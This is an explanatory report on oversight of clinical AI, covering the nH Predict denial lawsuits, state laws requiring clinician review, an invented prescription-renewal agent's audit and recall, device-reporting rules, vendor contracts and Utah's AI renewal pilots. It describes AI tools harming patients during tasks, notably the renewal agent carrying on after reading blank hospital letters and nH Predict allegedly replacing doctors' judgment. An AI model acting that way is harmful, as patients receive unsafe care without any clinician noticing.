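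News stories and social media posts say that nH Predict, a tool insurers use to estimate how long patients need care after leaving hospital, has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Potter, a critic of the industry, explains that 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Because the other denials were not tested on appeal, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

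An insurer that keeps losing appeals still has a reason to investigate, and each reversed case may expose a fault it can fix. The clinics should treat their own appeals the same way and leave them out of the agent's error rate.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken. Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91, and Potter reports that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth denied any use of the tool, according to the 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.*

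The patients in this case had four levels of appeal. The first two went to the same outside organisation, the third to a judge who hears Medicare disputes and the last to a Medicare appeals council. Patients must normally complete all four before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The court let them sue anyway, partly because of two allegations that it had to accept as true at that stage. One was that UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals, so patients had to start again. The other was that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, which kept them out of court.

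If the second allegation is true, the insurer also avoided final rulings that other patients could have used. A hospital could do the same unintentionally by giving persistent patients what they want without recording why.

The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these plans, but it let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions about care, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove how accurate the tool was to argue that the company broke that promise. A hospital that tells patients "your doctor reviews every request" should make sure that this is true.

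In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, contains no final ruling. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict.

Potter also describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that made the tool. According to those documents, naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A target like that gives an employee who thinks a patient needs another week a strong reason not to say so. The clinics should check how often pharmacists escalate but never punish a pharmacist for escalating in good faith.

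### Laws that require a clinician

California passed SB 1120, one of the first laws on AI in coverage decisions, in September 2024. Under the law, only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). AI can assist, but it may not deny care as medically unnecessary.

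Other states have followed. Arizona requires a clinician to review a request independently before the insurer denies it (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026). Seven states passed laws in 2026. More than a dozen states have rules of some kind (RISE, *AI health insurance laws*, 2026). Iowa's law allows AI to do the first review of a request but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it (Becker's, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026).

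It is unclear how far these laws will reach. The Medicare provision that defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth may also keep state AI laws from applying to Medicare Advantage. President Trump has issued an executive order against what he calls excessive state regulation of AI, and KFF Health News reports that states are resisting.

The laws also depend on how carefully the clinician reviews each case. Potter describes a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, which alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, too fast to read a medical record. A law that requires a clinician's decision needs some evidence of the review, such as the time spent and the documents opened.

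These laws guard against wrongful denials, but a renewal agent's wrongful approvals can be more dangerous, so a hospital shouldn't copy the laws unchanged. If the clinics required a pharmacist to review only the agent's refusals, the lisinopril renewal would still go through without a pharmacist seeing it.

### Patients who never find out

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. If the agent refuses to renew a patient's prescription, she will notice that she has no tablets, but she may think her doctor refused. A patient whom the sepsis model scores as safe gets no message, and a woman whose mammogram goes to one radiologist instead of two may never learn that software made the choice.

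Holland & Knight (2026) report that states continued this year to pass rules requiring healthcare providers to tell patients about AI tools and, in some cases, to get their consent. Alabama requires insurers to disclose that they use AI in their reviews. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, but the American Medical Association notes that those reports go to the state's insurance commissioner. The reports won't prompt a patient to appeal, though they may help the regulator find a pattern.

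A general notice in a stack of admission forms probably won't be enough, so the clinics should put the notice in the refusal message itself. In that message, they should explain that the agent refused the request because the last visit was more than 12 months ago, and that a pharmacist agreed. They should also include a phone number that a person answers and explain how to get an urgent decision.

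Notifying patients of every score would not work for a model that produces 48,000 scores a day, because the few messages that matter would be lost among the rest. Patients cannot complain about scores they do not know about, so the hospital itself has to look for errors in decisions like these.

### Appeals that come too late

The patients in the UnitedHealth case needed care straight away. When the insurer refused to pay, they had to pay for care themselves or go without while they appealed. The court accepted that this could cause harm that later payment would not repair, since the plaintiffs alleged that some patients got worse or died. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which benefits continued during the appeal and it had found no such harm.

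The clinics can often do something similar. A patient with four days of tablets left will run out three days before even a seven-day deadline. A short supply covers that gap, provided a clinician has checked that the drug is safe for her. It would be the wrong remedy for the woman with high potassium, who needs an urgent decision instead.

Some decisions leave no time for an appeal. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. When an AI misses a case of sepsis, for example, the patient may be too ill to object, and a panel that met the next morning could do little for him. He depends on a nurse noticing that he looks unwell, and she must be able to call a doctor to the bedside whatever the AI's risk score is.

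## Acting on audit findings

The pharmacist finds the unread letter on 8 March and a doctor stops the woman's lisinopril, but the agent is still running and will treat the next unreadable letter the same way. The clinics now have to decide what to do about the agent.

### A ladder of responses

Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, recommend that hospitals decide in advance what will make them issue an alert, stop a tool, return to an earlier version, or recalibrate and retest. For the invented clinics, the rules might look like this, from the mildest step to the most drastic:

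| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the single case | One output that could harm a patient | A clinician treating the patient | Same day |
| Search the log for similar cases | One serious error whose cause could recur | Medication-safety pharmacist | Within a day |
| Warn users | An error that users can spot, even if nobody knows the cause | The tool's owner | Within a day |
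| Change a threshold | Enough cases to show that misses or false alarms exceed the agreed limit | The board | Weeks, after tests on logged cases |
| Restrict the patient group | Errors concentrated in a group that staff can identify | The owner, or the person on call if harm could be severe | Same day if severe |
| Return to prior approval | Too many errors, of a kind a reviewer can see | The owner; the board confirms | One or two days |
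| Roll back a version | Errors that began with an update, and better results from the old version on the same cases | The owner, with IT and the vendor | Days |
| Suspend | Likely severe harm that no narrower step would contain | The person on call; the board confirms | Within an hour |
| Retire | Faults that survive repair, or no benefit to patients | The board | A planned date |

Staff can skip steps when responding to an audit finding. A step that is quick and easy to reverse needs little evidence, so one unread letter is enough to justify holding similar renewals that afternoon. A new threshold needs much more evidence because it affects every patient. At the hypothetical hospital, the sepsis software caught 24 of 40 cases one year and 16 of 40 after a cancer ward opened. If the software still caught 60% of cases on average, it would catch 16 or fewer out of 40 in only about one year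 in 100, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms on every ward, including those where the software's performance hasn't dropped. *High Time for Pathology AI* and *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, both advise finding the cause before retraining a model. In this hospital, the best solution may be a separate threshold for the cancer ward.

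When staff know the cause of an error, they don't need to wait for more cases before acting. One bad renewal reveals almost nothing about the agent's error rate. But the log shows that the agent received a file with no text and carried on, and it will presumably do the same with the next such file.

Besides error rates, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists unacceptable differences between patient groups and harm from how staff respond to an output as grounds for action. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* suggests suspending a tool after a serious error attributable to the system, but found no evaluation of whether such measures reduce harm. A board's limits are therefore a matter of judgment, and it should revise them as it learns.

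Prior human approval is less safe than its rank among oversight measures suggests, because reviewers can let many errors through, as the physicians in the message simulation did.

The board should also decide when a suspended tool can return, because the tool's owner may be under pressure to restart it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between the authority to override a tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to bring it back, and suggests testing the arrangement with drills.

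### One finding from detection to closure

Suppose the agent has been running for six months. On the afternoon of 8 March, the medication-safety pharmacist reads the log entry and asks the person on call to send every renewal with an unreadable document to a pharmacist first. A small program outside the agent redirects those renewals, and all others continue.

The next morning she looks for patients the agent has put at risk. Version 4.2 has made about 2,600 renewals since its release on 1 March, and 31 of them involved a document with no text. The woman's renewal is among them, which helps confirm that the search works. Reading the other 30 letters takes five hours. Most are appointment reminders, but one is from a kidney clinic that had halved a man's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The agent had renewed the old dose. A doctor calls him that day.

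While reading, the pharmacist notices that some scans produce only a readable letterhead, so her first search could not have found them. A second search, for documents of fewer than 50 words, finds 12 more renewals from the same eight days. It also shows that the previous version made the same mistake with letterheads, although it had correctly referred files with no text. If the clinics had rolled back to that version on the first day, they would have kept part of the fault and thought they had fixed it.

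The search now has to go back to the agent's first day, which adds about 280 renewals and 47 hours of reading. The pharmacist starts with the most dangerous drugs. On 12 March she finds a 70-year-old patient whose hospital had stopped her naproxen, a painkiller, because of a bleeding ulcer. The agent renewed the prescription in January, and in February the patient was back in hospital with another bleed.

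A clinician should call each patient whose hospital letter should have changed the prescription. She should explain that software renewed the drug without reading the letter, and say what harm this may have done and what the patient needs to do now. She should also apologise and give the patient the name and number of someone who will answer questions. If the patient has moved to another practice, she should also call the new doctor.

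It is less clear what to tell the other patients, whose letters had no bearing on their drugs. Sending some 300 warnings could frighten a few people into stopping tablets they need. But a clinic that decides alone who needs to know may be too easy on itself, so the board's patient members should help decide.

On 13 March the vendor reproduces the fault by running logged requests through versions 4.1 and 4.2. Version 4.1 treats an empty file as an error, while version 4.2 treats it as a letter with nothing to report. The vendor writes version 4.3, which refers any document of fewer than 50 words.

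The clinics test the new version on 300 requests with blank scans and 300 with only a letterhead. If it refers all 300 in a group, the upper limit on its failure rate for that type of scan is about 1% by the rule of three. They also repeat every pre-launch test, as *PRIME 2.0* recommends, because a repair can cause new faults. For example, version 4.3 might refer every patient whose record contains a short but readable note.

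Version 4.3 goes live on 6 April, and the board closes the finding on 11 May. By then, staff have reached every affected patient or recorded their attempts to do so, and the agent has referred all of the roughly 150 poor scans it received in the first four weeks after the release. An auditor who does not report to the agent's owner has checked the record. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* also calls for people outside the team that runs the tool to review systemic problems independently.

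The board adds scanned letters to the tests for every future update. It also keeps the small program running. The program takes no extra pharmacist time now that the agent refers the same cases, and it would catch the fault if it returned in a later version.

### When stopping a tool does harm

If the person on call had suspended the agent on 8 March, all 2,500 of the week's requests would have gone to pharmacists. If the pharmacists could free 40 hours and spent two minutes on each request, they would get through 1,200 and leave 1,300 waiting. If one patient in ten had less than a week's tablets left, about 130 of those waiting would run out. Running out of hay-fever tablets is a nuisance, but suddenly stopping some epilepsy or heart drugs can be dangerous. By comparison, unread letters were causing one or two seriously wrong renewals a week.

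A fallback plan can prevent much of this harm. If staff sort the queue by the date each patient's tablets run out, they can handle the 250 urgent requests first, and nobody needs to run out that week. The backlog still grows by 1,300 a week, so the clinics can't continue for long without more staff. The plan should specify where the extra staff hours will come from and which patients can have a short supply while they wait.

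Other tools need different fallbacks. A hospital that dropped its paper sepsis checklist when it bought alert software may have no organised screening once the software is off. Hospitals should keep the checklist and practise using it, especially since new staff may never have worked without the alerts.

Rolling back can also do harm, because the older version may bring back errors that the update fixed or may not work with the current records system. Staff should test the older version on recent logged requests before letting it make decisions again.

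Suspension is still the right response when nobody can tell which patients are at risk. The clinics could leave the agent running only because they could identify the dangerous renewals with a simple rule. If the agent had been mixing up patients' records at random, no such rule would have existed, and the backlog from suspending it would have done less harm than leaving it running.

### Reporting to regulators

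The second bleed may trigger a legal duty to report. Under the US rules for medical devices (21 CFR Part 803), a hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The period starts when staff learn of the event, so the clinics have until 26 March if the rules cover them and the agent. In that case, they cannot wait until they are sure that the naproxen caused the bleed.

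Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. Hospitals may report malfunctions that injured nobody, but they don't have to. The rules also cover nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres but exempt doctors' offices, so the invented clinics would need legal advice on whether they are covered.

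These rules apply to devices in general and do not require everything a reviewer of AI needs. A useful report would also include the software version, the inputs and the log entry. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August, and Health Data Management reports that the network has begun to receive cases. A report to ECRI could warn other hospitals, but it does not replace one required by law.

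In the EU, manufacturers have the main duty to report serious incidents. Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, they generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, but only ten for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. The Regulation requires member states to encourage health professionals and patients to report, but whether a hospital must report depends largely on national law.

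For AI that is a medical device, the incident rule in Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and leaves injuries to the device rules. If hospitals have reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous, Article 26 will require them to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, neither article is likely to change much for hospitals before December 2027.

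### FDA policy on updates and monitoring

Device makers have good reasons to update their models. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The datasets came from several fields, so the rate for clinical tools may differ.

The FDA lets makers plan such updates in advance through a Predetermined Change Control Plan, which describes each intended change, how the maker will develop and test it, and what risks it could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

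An update can therefore reach a hospital without the FDA having reviewed that version. The plan may set sensible tests, but the maker runs them, probably not on the hospital's own patients. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that these plans offer less structure for unplanned changes, such as drift, which are the most likely to create risk.

Policy on monitoring is less settled. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life in January 2025 but has not finalised it. Finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

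In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and regular clinician reviews of sampled outputs. The FDA also asks how manufacturers, hospitals and others should divide the work.

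If the FDA took this approach, hospital audits could become part of the case for letting a device stay on sale. That would be risky if the audits were as small as many boards can afford. But the FDA may not adopt it. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion that neither proposes nor changes policy, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received widely varying advice in more than 500 responses.

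The FDA has also hired ECRI to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in practice, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. In November, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and its chief executive gave no timetable. For now, US hospitals cannot rely on a national system to detect a decline in their software's performance.

### Tools outside the device rules

Some clinical AI is not a medical device under US law. According to Arnold & Porter, two of the tests for clinical decision support software are whether it supports a professional's judgment instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that only handles administration is generally not a device either, and an AI scribe that only writes up consultations may not be one.

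The renewal agent would fail both tests because no professional sees most of its renewals. That makes it a candidate for device regulation, but the clinics should ask the vendor for its legal position in writing. A tool's regulatory status can also change over time. Arnold & Porter give the example of a chatbot that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation goes on. Lee and colleagues warn that updates can turn a wellness or scheduling tool into one that guides treatment.

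If a tool is not a device, the FDA does not review its updates and Part 803 does not require anyone to report the injuries it causes. The hospital should therefore test each update itself, record each error in its incident system with the software version and the consequences for the patient, and tell the vendor. If an error causes harm, the hospital should search for other affected patients, just as it would if the tool were a device.

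European hospitals can also build devices for their own use under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, without the usual conformity assessment. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* covers this route up to the device's removal from service. The hospital has no vendor to call when such a device fails, so the board should make sure someone other than the developer can repair it or switch it off.

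### What the contract should allow

The clinics could respond quickly in March only because the vendor cooperated. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that the contract require this cooperation, including notice of material changes, access to version histories and logs, and deadlines for investigating and fixing problems.

The contract for the renewal agent might require the vendor to give the clinics 14 days' notice of any change that could affect which renewals the agent approves, and a test copy of the new version. The clinics could then have tested version 4.2 on old requests with scanned letters before 1 March. An urgent security repair can't wait 14 days, so the vendor should be able to install one immediately if it tells the clinics the same day.

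Requiring the vendor to announce its own releases may not be enough because, as Arnold & Porter point out, another company may supply and update the underlying model. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to report those updates, or to keep using the same version of the underlying model for as long as its supplier allows.

The clinics can't use their right to return to an earlier version if the vendor has deleted that version. They could ask the vendor to keep each old version available for 90 days after replacing it, which would cover most faults that appear soon after an update. The vendor may be unable to promise this if it depends on a model that another company may withdraw. In that case, the clinics will need a fallback that doesn't use the agent.

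The contract should also name who must respond first to a suspected fault. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* recommends settling this before anyone classifies the fault as a user, model or regulatory problem. Otherwise the agent can keep renewing prescriptions while the vendor blames the clinic's scanner and the clinic blames the model. The contract should let the clinics tell the vendor's other customers about a fault, since those customers' patients may be in the same danger.

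Finally, the clinics need the right to restrict or suspend the agent without the vendor's consent and without paying for the time it is off. If each day of suspension costs them thousands of dollars in fees, the person on call has a reason to put off suspending the agent until another case goes badly.

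## Utah's AI prescription renewals, a full case of phased review

Utah is testing a prescription renewal agent from Doctronic, a health technology company founded in 2023, under a contract that the state can end at any time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule that would stop a company from testing an AI product, if the agency that enforces the rule consents. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, and both offices signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the programme on 6 January 2026 as the first of its kind in the country, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

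### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its title. It includes Doctronic's proposal, which sets out the process step by step.

A patient opens an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription histories. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. The software then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request.

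The software may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

Lisinopril is one of about 190 permitted drugs, so the woman from the invented clinic could use this service. Doctronic's software would never receive her scanned letter, and Surescripts would show her tablets but not her potassium level. She would have to answer a question about recent tests, and she might easily not know her result.

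Doctronic cited a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations as evidence that its software was ready. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2%. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. It tested urgent care, which is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe.

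### Three phases and no pass mark

The agreement reduces human review in steps:

| Phase | Who is in it | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with an analysis of escalated cases every quarter |

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

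The state has since changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must still approve each move.

Requiring 250 checked renewals for each group of drugs is an improvement over requiring 250 in total. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 renewals come to little more than one per drug, and the most dangerous drugs might hardly have appeared. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance. But one class includes both aspirin and the much stronger anti-clotting drugs apixaban and rivaroxaban, so it could still qualify mainly on its easier cases.

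Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible, by the rule of three, with a serious error rate as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83.

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but gives no figures for them. In phase 1 they are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that physicians agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, how satisfied patients are, and how long a renewal takes. Without figures, the state and the company could wait until they see the results to decide what is good enough. The approval rate is also hard to interpret, since it rises both when the software improves and when it approves requests it shouldn't.

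Doctronic must report any complaint or harm it learns of, but it may not hear about many of them. The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert about the renewal. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors, although the renewal does appear in the Surescripts history. If a patient is hospitalized with a bleed, the staff may not know that an AI renewed her blood thinner or whom to tell.

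### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

Out of 100 requests, the first physician agreed with about 66 renewals and 19 escalations, or about 85% of the software's decisions, assuming that the 69% applies to every escalation. The higher figure of 97% covers only recommended renewals and counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it.

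Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives percentages without case counts, so readers can't calculate the margin of error for the 91% figure from its report. The margin would be about six percentage points either way if physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, and about two if they reviewed 1,000.

The main weakness of Phase 1 is that the physicians saw only what the AI had gathered, and a bigger sample would not fix that. Phase 1 therefore tests the software's judgment much better than it tests the interview. To test both, the state could obtain the full medical records of a random sample of patients and ask physicians to decide from those.

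The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Matching the rate at which reviewers agree with each other is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but it is a modest one, because physicians who review the same records often disagree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish both agreement rates, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

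The slides present the system's caution as a strength. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Some of the escalations were probably unnecessary, and each one delays a patient's tablets. But a version that approves more renewals would be a different product, so physicians should check a new set of its renewals before the state treats the earlier results as evidence for it.

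After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit, because the plan left most measures of benefit to later phases, but patients and pharmacists had described advantages such as service at any hour and in several languages.

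The published agreement rates are still based on the judgments of Doctronic's own physicians. As of October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ included no results from the independent review.

### Testing Legion Health's pass marks

The agreement with a second company, Legion Health, includes figures that Doctronic's lacks. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Physicians review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI's decisions must match theirs more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians review every case afterwards, and the required rate rises to more than 99%. Monthly random samples follow, according to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce.

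More than 98% of 250 means at most four disagreements, and more than 99% of 1,000 means at most nine. If physicians would disagree with a share p of the AI's decisions in the long run, the chance of passing the first test is the sum of the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 disagreements:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 cases are disagreements. The second test works the same way, with 1,000 cases and k from 0 to 9.

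| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

The first test can let through a system that is clearly below standard. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% passes about one time in eight. The test also fails a system with a rate of 1%, which is good enough, about one time in nine. The second test is much better at catching a poor system, but by then the prescriptions are reaching patients before a physician sees them. Over 1,000 requests, a system at 3% would make about 30 decisions that a physician would dispute. If the state counted disagreements as they occurred and stopped at the tenth, it would stop after about 330 requests on average.

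Retries could undo much of this protection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. But if the company could try again with 250 new requests without improving anything, a system at 3% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The marks also look very high compared with Doctronic's results. A system with 91% agreement would have almost no chance of passing Legion's first test. Even at 97%, the rate after Doctronic's second review, it would pass only 13% of the time. Psychiatric renewals may be easier to agree on, but if two careful physicians would differ on 2% of them, an AI that made no mistakes could fail.

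A company that needs 99% agreement has a reason to choose lenient reviewers, or to count a disputed case as a success if a second physician approves it, as in Doctronic's 97% figure. The state's summary does not specify how to count such cases. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how serious errors are, so a stricter limit on serious errors, judged by physicians the company does not pay, would be more useful than raising the required agreement by another percentage point.

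Legion's AI must pass a case to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, a case flagged on Friday afternoon could wait until Wednesday afternoon, which is too long for a suicidal patient.

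### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board, which is responsible for protecting the public, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because somebody has to check for side effects and new interactions and confirm that the dose is still right. Without these checks, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

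The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the members that the board is advisory and objected to their writing the letter outside a public meeting.

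The state's best argument was that a physician approved every renewal. That made an emergency suspension hard to justify in April, although clinicians miss many errors in experiments, so approval guarantees less than officials implied. The argument will no longer apply once phase 2 begins. The board will still have the same objection then, and it will still lack the power to stop the program.

A separate dispute concerns who should make the decision. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. Both sides have a point, because doctors advised the state before the launch but have no vote on the board.

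Other physicians' groups share the board's concerns. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on judgment, context and accountability as well as on reaching an answer. In June the 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, a milder request than suspension. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, is more favourable and calls the safeguards meaningful.

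Doctronic's founders answered that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They pointed to 125,000 US deaths a year among people who do not take their drugs as prescribed. They are right that delays in renewing prescriptions can hurt people, and a fair comparison has to count that harm. But Pavelle has attributed only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who cannot afford the drug. On his figures, that is at most about 37,500 deaths, and faster renewals could prevent only some of them.

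The argument did change how Utah reviews new proposals. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office. New proposals go to this group and to outside clinicians, including members of the state's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, before approval. The state would have avoided much of the trouble by doing this before January.

### Records, liability and riskier drugs

In May 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to look at a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares three options. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. Under the middle option, Doctronic would recommend both, and a patient who declined could still get the renewal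 after giving a reason. The third option was to change nothing.

The Office chose the middle one. It pointed out that ordinary renewals are often made without a close look at the record too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own files. The Office also worried about losing patients, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

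The comparison with ordinary care is partly fair, but the memorandum contains a good counterargument. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, but a chatbot can do neither. The Office also acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews. The concern about patients without a doctor is weaker than it seems, because under the strict option they could have had the free appointment instead.

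Another of the Office's reasons is that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin. It goes on to propose blood tests for several other drugs on the list:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes; physician visit at about 90 days, then twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
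| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at 90 days |

The memorandum proposes a blood test that includes potassium for patients on chlorthalidone, but not for those on lisinopril. The woman with high potassium would be safer under the new rules only if she agreed to share her records or to attend an appointment where someone ordered a test.

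The third set of changes concerns liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office wanted Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the limit for claims about renewals under the programme. Its FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either have malpractice insurance covering AI or self-insure.

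Insurance does not determine who is legally at fault. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor and member of the state's advisory group, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

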